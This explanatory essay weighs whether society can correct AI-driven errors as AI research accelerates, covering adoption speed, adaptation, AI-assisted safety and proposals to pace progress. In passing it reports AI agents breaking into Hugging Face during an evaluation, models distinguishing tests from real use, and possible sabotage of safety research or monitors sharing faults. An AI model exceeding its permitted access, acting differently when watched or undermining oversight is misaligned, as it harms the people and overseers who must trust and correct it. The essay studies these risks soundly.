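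The rise is steep, but the index measures who does the work and gives little indication of how fast it gets done. If the tasks Claude led had once taken 26 per cent of the total time and now took none, and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would be finished only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because supervision takes time. The ratings may also be unreliable. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, then had Claude study how staff carried them out and a separate Claude model grade the level of automation. An error common to Claude models could affect both steps.

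Anthropic's figures more directly support the idea of asymmetric acceleration. About 30,000 AI agents work on its main internal platform at any moment. Its monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further review, and about 50 of these reach a person. In its programming work, human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic cited Amdahl's law, under which the steps that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole process. As long as the company requires human review, the review bottleneck therefore slows the work as a whole. If it drops that requirement, the work can speed up, but more errors may get through.

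Evidence from outside the companies is more modest. The research organisation METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took them about 16 hours. The Decoder reports that the AI agents, which started from the March 2026 record and could each spend up to $10,000, made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit and leave the rest to people. A heavily optimised program has few easy improvements left, so the contest may understate what AI adds to newer research.

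Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the whole loop. They ask whether progress would become "self-sustaining", meaning that it would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which it improves, and C the capability of AI systems. Acceleration sustains itself if

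ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1,

where each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1 per cent. The first term describes how existing discoveries affect the next ones, and is usually well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The product describes the loop through AI: better algorithms make more capable systems, which then find better algorithms.

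From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues find that the condition holds if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by roughly 9 per cent since coding agents launched. That is about 60 per cent of what the condition requires, though they think the loop is getting stronger.

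A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a good deal. On these figures, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.6 per cent through better AI researchers, then another 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent. If the loop stayed at that strength, algorithms would eventually improve about two and a half times as fast as they would without it. METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, saying the report overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially well before AI did all of it.

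All these numbers are uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists who wrote the paper call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also find no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that might prevent one. One bottleneck could be the part of the process that AI does not improve. Suppose training a model takes two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI makes one step need almost none, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt.

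The speed of AI progress may not reveal in time whether that progress has become self-reinforcing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that progress can cross this threshold before it visibly speeds up, and can also be rapid without crossing it. When several companies share improvements, the industry as a whole can cross the threshold even though no single company has. A regulator that waited for a clear jump in capabilities would therefore add a detection delay to the time it needed to respond.

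### If the acceleration is moderate

On present evidence, a moderate speed-up is easier to defend than a century of change in a decade. If change became twice as fast and errors arrived twice as often, an office that can correct 100 errors a month and now receives 40 would receive 80. Its average time from receiving an error to correcting it would rise from half a day to a day and a half. An office with the same capacity that now receives 50 would receive 100, and its backlog would never stabilize. Doubling the pace would overwhelm offices that already use at least half their capacity, while the rest would keep up but take somewhat longer.

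Some compounding errors would similarly escape control while others would not. An authority that reacts to an error's size after a 12-month delay cannot control an error that doubles in less than 8.3 months. If growth rates also double, an error that used to double every year would double every six months and escape control. One that used to double every three years would double every 18 months and remain manageable. Authorities could fail at some tasks while performing well at most, which would make the overall problem easy to miss.

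Harm may not speed up as much as AI research does, since most kinds of damage can occur only once new systems are in use. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, but not at most work in the wider economy. In that case, hospitals and schools would have time to adjust, and the pressure would fall on those who oversee AI developers or defend computer networks. OpenAI writes of its work on automated research that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

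Slower progress would do less to prevent the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because that loss comes from AI taking over work, however quickly it does so. Slower progress would give people more time, while employers and governments still need them, to use that leverage to secure rights and income that do not depend on their work.

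## The case that society adapts in time

Some people expect society to adapt in time even if AI research does not slow down. They argue that a new capability does little good or harm until people use it, and that most organisations take years to start using it and find many of its faults along the way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

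### From laboratory to workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages by which a technology enters society. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. In adoption, a person or firm decides to use a product, and in diffusion, use spreads more widely, often with changes to jobs, company structures and laws. A laboratory breakthrough directly shortens only the first stage. Even if AI took over AI research, a hospital would still have to buy the resulting product, test it and retrain its staff.

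Electricity followed this pattern. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, and factory owners who installed it gained little. The large gains came after they had rearranged their factories around production lines, given workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them, all of which they had to work out by experiment.

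Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old methods. One hospital tool shows why buyers are cautious. The software company Epic built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model seemed accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which could not help doctors detect cases they had not yet recognized.

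Safety concerns also slow product development. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to beat any human at chess. Self-driving cars also improved through experience, but their development took more than two decades because engineers could not safely expand each round of road testing much beyond the last.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies that rushed did worse in the self-driving car market. Waymo, the most cautious of the main companies, has the best safety record. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. A few companies in one industry are weak evidence, but the mechanism is believable because crashes are visible and easy to trace to a company. The same mechanism worked badly for social media. Researchers still dispute which harms recommendation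 algorithms cause, competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely on them more, and regulators acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Their case is therefore stronger for self-driving cars than for AI companions.

Slow adoption helps society correct errors because the damage takes longer to double. If the number of offices using a faulty program doubles every two years instead of every two months, the harm grows by about 40 per cent instead of 64-fold during a 12-month delay in responding.

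### Small failures first

Gradual release could also reveal errors while they are still small. AI companies call this iterative deployment. They release a system early, to few users or with limited powers, and extend it once they have fixed the faults they find. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, an early language model, which it published in four sizes between February and November 2019 while watching for misuse.

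The argument for this approach starts from the limits of testing. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected users to go beyond a few turns. Google seems not to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures before release. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, both faults look obvious in hindsight, and fortunately neither product was used to make important decisions.

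People outside the company also learn from a release. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor issued a joint statement in Asterisk with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* calls the spread of AI through the economy generally good, partly because it helps people discover what AI does badly and lets defenders practise with it. The two groups do not, however, recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

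Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to systems that pursue the wrong goal. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might try to steal them. Its owner would shut it down, so a system with that flaw would never be given important decisions. This assumes that the flaw appears while the stakes are low. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that can do this might behave well until the stakes rise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

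Some faults may also appear only at scale, for instance when thousands of copies of a program react to one another, and a trial with a hundred users would not reveal them. A developer can withdraw a faulty model that runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), anyone can keep a copy. OpenAI could not recall the smaller versions of GPT-2 after publishing them, though it could still hold back the larger ones.

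### Defences outside the model

Society can also prepare before anything fails. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. It describes harm as a sequence in which a developer creates a capability, the capability becomes available, and someone uses it dangerously, causing an initial harm that leads to a wider impact. Adaptation can take the form of avoidance, which makes the dangerous use less likely; defence, which makes that use less likely to cause the initial harm; or remedy, which limits the wider impact.

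Suppose a criminal wants to use a language model to write personalised emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving him access to its files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details, and courts can deter it with penalties. If he tries anyway, trained staff may spot the emails, and those who fall for them may not have access to the most sensitive files. If he still gets in and sells files to a foreign government, false documents that the company planted among the real ones will make the files less useful.

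Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to elections and to vital infrastructure.

| | Election manipulation | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make interference a crime; check that social media users are human | Agree internationally on how to bring attackers to justice; detect intrusions better |
| Defence | Run public awareness campaigns; show where images and videos came from | Use AI in cyber defence; share warnings between organisations |
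| Remedy | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, hold the vote again | Keep spare capacity; plan rapid repairs; compensate victims |

Some of these measures work even when nobody notices the danger in time. For example, a power grid with spare capacity can keep running after an attack that no one foresaw. Compensation is a weaker remedy because it cannot reverse deaths.

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI itself, much as countries prepare for a warmer climate while also cutting emissions. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, favouring resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, and rejecting most of what they call nonproliferation, such as licences to build powerful models or bans on publishing their weights. They point out that a model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. Email filters and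 secure browsers can stop the fraud regardless of who or what wrote the message.

Falling training costs also make it harder to control AI development. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, which implies that the cost halved about every seven months. A rule that covered every model above a fixed level of ability would soon have to cover small firms and eventually, perhaps, individuals. Restricting AI development to a few approved companies would create a different danger, because a flaw in one model could expose every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows computers in the 2000s.

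Early-warning systems and whistleblower protections would help however AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the value of releasing models openly depends more on how AI develops. Open release spreads defensive tools and limits the power of any one company, but it might make a superintelligent system harder to control if anyone built one. They cautiously recommend open release and want governments to be ready to change course.

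### How long defenders have

How well resilience works depends on how much warning defenders get. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner imagines a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks AI is like this because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so fast. Restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but they become more invasive and less effective over time.

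She calls the period between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help infrastructure operators secure their systems. They could also gain time by delaying open releases or forecasting dangerous capabilities.

Recent estimates suggest that the buffer is short. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put open models about four months behind the leading ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A power company that needs 12 months to replace vulnerable equipment would have to begin eight months before the capability first appeared to finish within a four-month buffer, or five months before to finish within a seven-month one. A software company that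 can repair a flaw in weeks has much less need to forecast the capability.

These lags are averages, and a particular capability may spread sooner. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request. But attackers may also need time to learn how to use a capability once they have it, which would give defenders a little longer.

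Toner expects society to struggle despite the buffer if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years. She also excludes loss of control over AI systems from her argument. There may be no buffer against that danger, because the first system capable of it could cause the harm itself.

### How fast people are adopting AI

AI adoption among American firms looks gradual. The share using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026, or roughly half a percentage point a month. At that pace, it would reach half of firms in early 2031. However, this measure counts every firm equally, whatever its size, so it can miss heavy use by a few large employers.

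ChatGPT has reached 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor have warned against reading much into such totals. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in 2025, adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. They sum this up as "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people take much longer to change how they work than a company takes to offer everyone a new capability.

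This is a good argument about productivity but a weaker one about errors, because a chatbot can give someone bad advice without any change to how a firm works. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that the election manipulation many people had predicted did not materialise, while the harms of chatbots that flatter their users, including cases of delusion known as "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. These harms spread through private conversations while society was watching for election manipulation.

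The same guide describes another protection that people have lost. In the 1990s most households started using the internet gradually, as prices fell and after some practice at work or at a friend's house. New AI features now reach everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes adoption feel much faster than it is. Releasing features to everyone at once also leaves fewer late adopters who can learn from other people's mistakes, as American regulators did with thalidomide.

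### Attackers and developers do not wait

The main objection is that the fastest users matter more than the average. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but many doctors have started consulting ChatGPT without waiting for hospital approval. The essay cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

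Narayanan and Kapoor point instead to a survey by the American Medical Association. Most of the doctors surveyed used AI, but the survey counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The two studies measured different things, and neither percentage shows whether patients are at greater risk. Doctors can catch errors by asking a chatbot what they might have missed, but they can also introduce errors by copying its answer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice suits and professional codes to keep most doctors to the first use.

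The journalist Derek Thompson credits Narayanan and Kapoor with showing that bubbles, monopolies and job losses have accompanied many earlier technologies. He accepts their view of the labour market but thinks AI's risks could justify extraordinary government action. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), concedes that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Slow diffusion therefore does not protect against deliberate misuse, and their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

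People who expect society to adapt in time draw encouragement from fuzzers, programs that find software flaws by trying huge numbers of inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders still gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had fuller access to the systems being tested. But in the early years of internet crime, before security improved, fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

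Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they think poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Whether society adapts "in time" depends on which services fail first, because a shopping site can reopen the next day, but patients may die if a hospital loses its systems during an emergency.

Preparation also needs public money and cooperation among many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. Rivalry between countries might motivate governments to do better. An essay from the research organisation RAND counts managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races between nations, because accidents and misuse reduce what a country gains from AI. But governments may not act on this before a serious failure.

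AI developers are the hardest case for the view that society adapts in time. The AI Futures Project argues that they face few of the barriers that slow hospitals, since they are expert users, are not heavily regulated and can use their newest models at once. In 2026, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research and development to about a quarter of it in six months. By contrast, the share of American firms using AI at all, a much lower bar, rose by only four percentage points in eight months.

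Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, it still needs real-world data and permission to act in the world. Such limits hold only if people enforce them, and METR reported that OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to keep improving itself.

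The joint statement in Asterisk gives a clearer test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within the next decade. The statement defines this as AI that can do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and cheaper. The three *AI 2027* authors put their median dates for it at 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both groups expect AI to match or beat experts on most of today's benchmarks within a few years, so high scores on them will not show which group is right.

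Both groups also agree that a rapid, secret rise in capabilities inside a company would be dangerous. Outsiders cannot begin adapting to a system until they know about it. The joint statement therefore calls for independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and prompt disclosure of new capabilities and safety incidents. Six months later, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government even on transparency and auditing, on which both groups agree.

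## The case that AI can speed correction enough

Independent audits and prompt disclosure would let outsiders learn about dangerous AI systems sooner, but people would still have to interpret the reports and agree on a response. Some researchers expect AI to do much of that work. If AI shortens the response delay as much as it speeds up the harm, society can keep up.

Societies have previously used a technology to counter the dangers it created. Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, gives the example of cars in Wiblin's *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...* (2026), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but police use cars too. The leading AI companies similarly plan to use AI to make later AI safe. Cotra thinks the principle is sound but that there may be little time to apply it, perhaps a year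 between AI automating AI research and AI becoming uncontrollable.

### Getting the safeguard there first

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes three kinds of useful application. Epistemic applications, such as forecasting and fact-checking tools, help people anticipate and understand problems. Coordination applications help rivals find agreements and verify compliance. Risk-targeted applications address a particular danger, for example by screening for attempts to synthesise a new pandemic virus or by automating research into AI safety.

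Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring an important tool forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable products soon after they become feasible. They expect that commercially attractive tools could be brought forward by weeks or months, and tools that companies neglect by many months or even years.

Even a small gain in speed can matter if it puts the safeguard in place before the danger arrives. Suppose the adaptation buffer lasts four months and a defence takes six months to build. Attackers then have two months without opposition. If earlier preparation saves three months, the defence is ready a month before the attackers are. The same three months would achieve much less if the defence were going to arrive three years late, so the argument is strongest where the gap is small, though people may not know in advance where that is.

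Developers can gain this time by collecting training data, such as records of past mistakes for a tool meant to prevent bad decisions, and by devising tests that reward good performance. They can also build scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Companies and governments can reserve computing power for protective research. If an adequate model already exists, the most useful work may be designing a better interface or preparing an agency to use the model. People can do much of this without anyone else's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires agreement among competitors.

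Cheap AI labour could also make new forms of correction practical. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt imagine a database that checks each new piece of information against everything already in it and flags where a strategy may need rethinking. Few organisations could afford to have people do this for every decision.

### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a contest between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI helps developers build more capable AI, which helps them build the next generation. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already handle safely to make more capable systems safe, assess the risk of building them, and restrain development when the risk is too high. If this succeeds, people gain safe access to more capable AI, which can do the next round of this work better.

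Carlsmith's condition is that a developer's most advanced AI must never be more capable than the developer can handle safely. The safety loop can meet this condition by outpacing the capabilities loop, so that the level the developer can handle safely rises fast enough, or by restraining the capabilities loop. Restraint also deprives the safety loop of labour from more capable AI.

Even if AI eventually makes safety research progress faster than capabilities, the speedup can come too late. Suppose the level of capability a developer can handle safely (S) starts 10 points above its AI's actual capability (C), and C rises by 3 points a month while S rises by 1. The margin will disappear after five months. If AI becomes good enough at safety research after four months to raise S by 4 points a month, the margin shrinks to 2 points and then grows again. If this happens after six months, C is already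 2 points above S, and S needs two more months to catch up. The developer will then have spent three months with AI it cannot handle safely.

Carlsmith acknowledges that capability is not a single number. One reader of his essay added that each company has its own C and S, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. A careful company's research therefore protects the public only if less careful companies adopt it, or if it helps others defend against those companies' systems.

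Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI can radically improve safety but cannot overpower humanity, given the precautions around it. He is unsure whether this period will exist or last long enough to be useful, and he suggests it as a natural point to slow down.

### Defensive acceleration

Carlsmith relates his proposal to "d/acc", which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised or democratic. Buterin wants people to develop defensive technologies faster than harmful ones, to protect against dangers as different as Covid and authoritarian government. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the general approach "differential technological development" in 2002. Carlsmith's version focuses more narrowly on AI labour and the danger of losing control of AI.

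Some defensive technologies work even if institutions remain slow. Lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light, which inactivates airborne germs, could slow an epidemic before anyone noticed it. That can help as much as a faster response. Other technologies are harder to classify as defensive. A program that finds security flaws helps companies fix them, but it also helps criminals who exploit them first.

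Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes 19 tools that its researchers think near-term AI could support. Together, the tools could help at every stage of correction.

| Stage | Example of a tool | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Automated analysis of public information | Look behind news reports for hidden facts and incentives |
| Finding the cause | Provenance tracing | Show where a claim or figure came from and how robust it is |
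| Deciding | Forecasting and automated negotiation | Estimate what is likely to happen; find deals using information that each side keeps confidential |
| Carrying out | Fast arbitration | Settle disputes cheaply through a neutral system |
| Checking | Confidential monitoring | Verify that parties keep an agreement without exposing their secrets |

If an agency takes six months to notice a harm, four to decide what to do and two to act, its response takes twelve months. If such tools cut noticing to one month and deciding to two, the response would take five months, and a harm that doubles every two months would grow less than 6-fold in that time instead of 64-fold. But even if noticing and deciding were instant, acting would still take two months, during which a harm that doubles every month would quadruple.

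Negotiation tools can help people who have failed to find an agreement that would benefit them all, but they help less when one side profits from the error. For example, employers who avoided paying injured workers under the old American liability laws had little reason to want a better system, even if an AI had clearly explained its benefits.

### Work that is hard to check

AI tends to improve fastest at tasks where success is quick to recognise. As Cotra points out, developers can train a model to write code by checking whether the code runs, but they need a year to learn whether it can carry out a one-year plan. This could give the capabilities loop a lasting advantage.

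Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), deals with this problem. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. One commenter on the essay argues that this research ultimately depends on fallible human judgement, whereas companies can measure capabilities by objective results such as revenue. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but they might be unable to recover from a failure of alignment.

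Carlsmith concedes that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. But he argues that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest, because researchers can test it with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. He would automate that part first and use it to help automate the more philosophical part. Another commenter objects that people can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has a particular gap, but not its claim that the paper has no gaps. Carlsmith replies that, unless the AI is deliberately withholding ideas, developers face much the same difficulty when they ask it for a better model design.

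The comparison is weaker for monitoring. A company that misses a better design can keep using the old one, but a harm that a monitor misses may keep growing. Missed harms may also leave no record, whereas people can identify false alarms by investigating them. Researchers could discover the failures of Epic's sepsis tool because they had patients' records to compare with its warnings. Such records may not exist for a new kind of fraud or a slow loss of professional skill.

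Developers can score a forecasting tool's predictions once the outcomes are known. Forethought's sketch of tools for strategic awareness contrasts such tools with a scenario planner, which would simulate hundreds of possible futures, with AI playing the people involved and judging what follows from their choices. A planner's account of 2030 could be coherent but wrong, and nobody could fully check it until then. Testing the planner on past events would help somewhat, but even for forecasting, the most important questions are often those for which the past offers the least guidance.

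### Help that comes too late

AI might automate AI research long before it becomes useful for making the results safer. Cotra describes a case in which people know for six months or a year that AI research is accelerating, but the AI doing it is good at little else. Some defences also need factories, stockpiles or years of public debate, which AI may not be able to speed up much. She therefore recommends starting on those defences now.

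She also has a partial answer for the rest. If AI is good at AI research, developers can use some of that research to make AI better at biodefence or moral philosophy. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues more generally that people can influence the order in which AI changes society. It argues for a path on which AI first improves how people find information and coordinate, so that they are better prepared when AI begins to improve itself. Forethought's researchers think current systems are close to making this possible, and that technology rarely advances by large jumps.

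Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that a temporary lead in building these tools is valuable if it comes at a crucial time, even though market competition might soon produce the same tools or new models might make them obsolete. They also favour investments that should last longer, such as good datasets, over software built around one model.

Slow adoption may protect society from faulty AI, but courts and regulators may be just as slow to adopt AI that finds faults. Cotra worries that government red tape could leave regulators with "horses and buggies" while the companies they oversee have fast cars. Forethought adds that a tool can benefit an organisation and still go unused unless someone inside is willing to stake their reputation on it. A better tool will not shorten an agency's response delay until the agency changes how it works.

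### Who else the tools would help

Tools meant for safety could also speed up AI in general, since automating one field of research may teach developers how to automate others. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this drawback and weigh it against the benefit of having the tools earlier. They expect the effect to be very small for applications such as automated negotiation, which have little to do with building more powerful models.

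Forethought is more worried that coordination tools could help cliques take and keep power. A group able to make binding commitments could use credible threats to extort others, and humanity could commit itself to choices it would later regret. It also warns that if forecasts keep improving with more computing power, the richest users will have the best foresight and could use it to manipulate everyone else.

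It recommends distributing such tools widely, and describes its view that they would do more good than harm as a judgement call worth revisiting. Wide distribution would reduce the advantage of any one group, but some tools depend on information that only a government or large company holds. A government that monitors society to find policy failures could use the same system to silence critics, and would then lose the people who, in Popper's account, expose its mistakes.

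### Trusting AI to correct AI

Some researchers think this plan has its steps in the wrong order. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that developers must solve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively to help solve it. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave the technical problem to the enhanced humans. One concern is that a power-seeking AI could do good work on capabilities while quietly sabotaging safety research.

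One reply is Carlsmith's proposed sweet spot, in which people would rely on AI that cannot yet overpower them. Cotra is fairly optimistic that developers can restrict and supervise early systems well enough to get useful work from them, even without trusting their motives. If they can't, she thinks society would be in a bad position even if it slowed down, because it would have to solve the remaining problems without AI's help.

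*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if they had no hidden objective and made no attempt at sabotage, because much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that people find hard to supervise. A developer might then release a dangerous system in good faith. This is a serious problem for Carlsmith's safety loop, in which one generation of AI helps people decide whether the next is safe.

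This problem is less serious for tools with narrower tasks. An agency can test a program that screens DNA orders against known dangerous sequences without first solving alignment in general. Forethought still expects doubts about whether models are subtly biased to hold back some applications, and suggests testing models for qualities such as honesty. Such tests may miss a fault that the monitor shares with the systems it checks.

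### What would have to be true

This position requires AI to shorten the whole response delay by at least the same proportion as damage doubling times fall. AI must also add capacity wherever errors become more numerous, though it does not have to correct every error.

| The position needs | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|
| Tools that find new kinds of error | Good test scores, but many missed harms in actual use |
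| Institutions that adopt them in time | Agencies still running trials after the harm has spread |
| Short human stages | Earlier warnings, but decisions and repairs as slow as before |
| More benefit to defenders than to attackers or would-be autocrats | Attackers or would-be autocrats gaining more from the same tools |
| Monitors that fail independently | Monitors and the systems they watch making the same mistakes |
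| Enough AI labour for correction | Companies using nearly all of it to increase capabilities |

Cotra thinks the companies' plan is most likely to fail because they put too little AI labour into it. When she gave the interview in October 2025, companies had made no numerical commitments about how much labour they would move from capabilities to safety, and they would face intense competition just when they needed to move it. In her example, a company has AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people and assigns the equivalent of 100 to safety. That might be more safety researchers than the company had before, but it would be only 0.1 per cent of its AI labour.

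## The case for slowing change until correction catches up

If AI companies use little of their AI labour to correct errors, or if hearings, repairs and votes take as long as ever, people can still try to slow AI-driven change. When an error compounds, halving the growth rate of the harm helps as much as halving the response time.

Most proposals to slow AI development would reduce errors less directly. Postponing a new model will not slow the spread of frauds that rely on today's AI. But if new models arrive less often, new kinds of error will appear less often, and defenders will have longer to prepare for the next dangerous capability.

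A short slowdown shrinks the backlog only temporarily. Suppose an office can correct 100 errors a month and receives 110. If arrivals fell to 50 a month for six weeks, the office would clear 75 errors from its backlog. Once arrivals returned to 110, the backlog would grow back to its old size in seven and a half months, unless the office had used the slowdown to increase its capacity or remove a cause of the errors.

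### From faster laws to slower laboratories

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. He says he did not ask for binding rules sooner because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have missed the worst of them. Anthropic instead backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. By the time he considered the evidence strong enough for mandatory testing, he feared that governments' measures were at least a year behind the technology.

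That essay calls for faster government. It proposes independent tests of powerful models, with authority for officials to block dangerous ones, and quicker approval of medicines, which now takes seven to eight years. In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for a way to slow AI, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and about 90 more soon joined. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Notebookcheck, which also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement.

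The signers wanted the means to slow AI progress in case it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to stop or pause. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for a slowdown because AI's growing role in building its successors had sped up progress since the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

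Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that the evaluators can check whether the company keeps its promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

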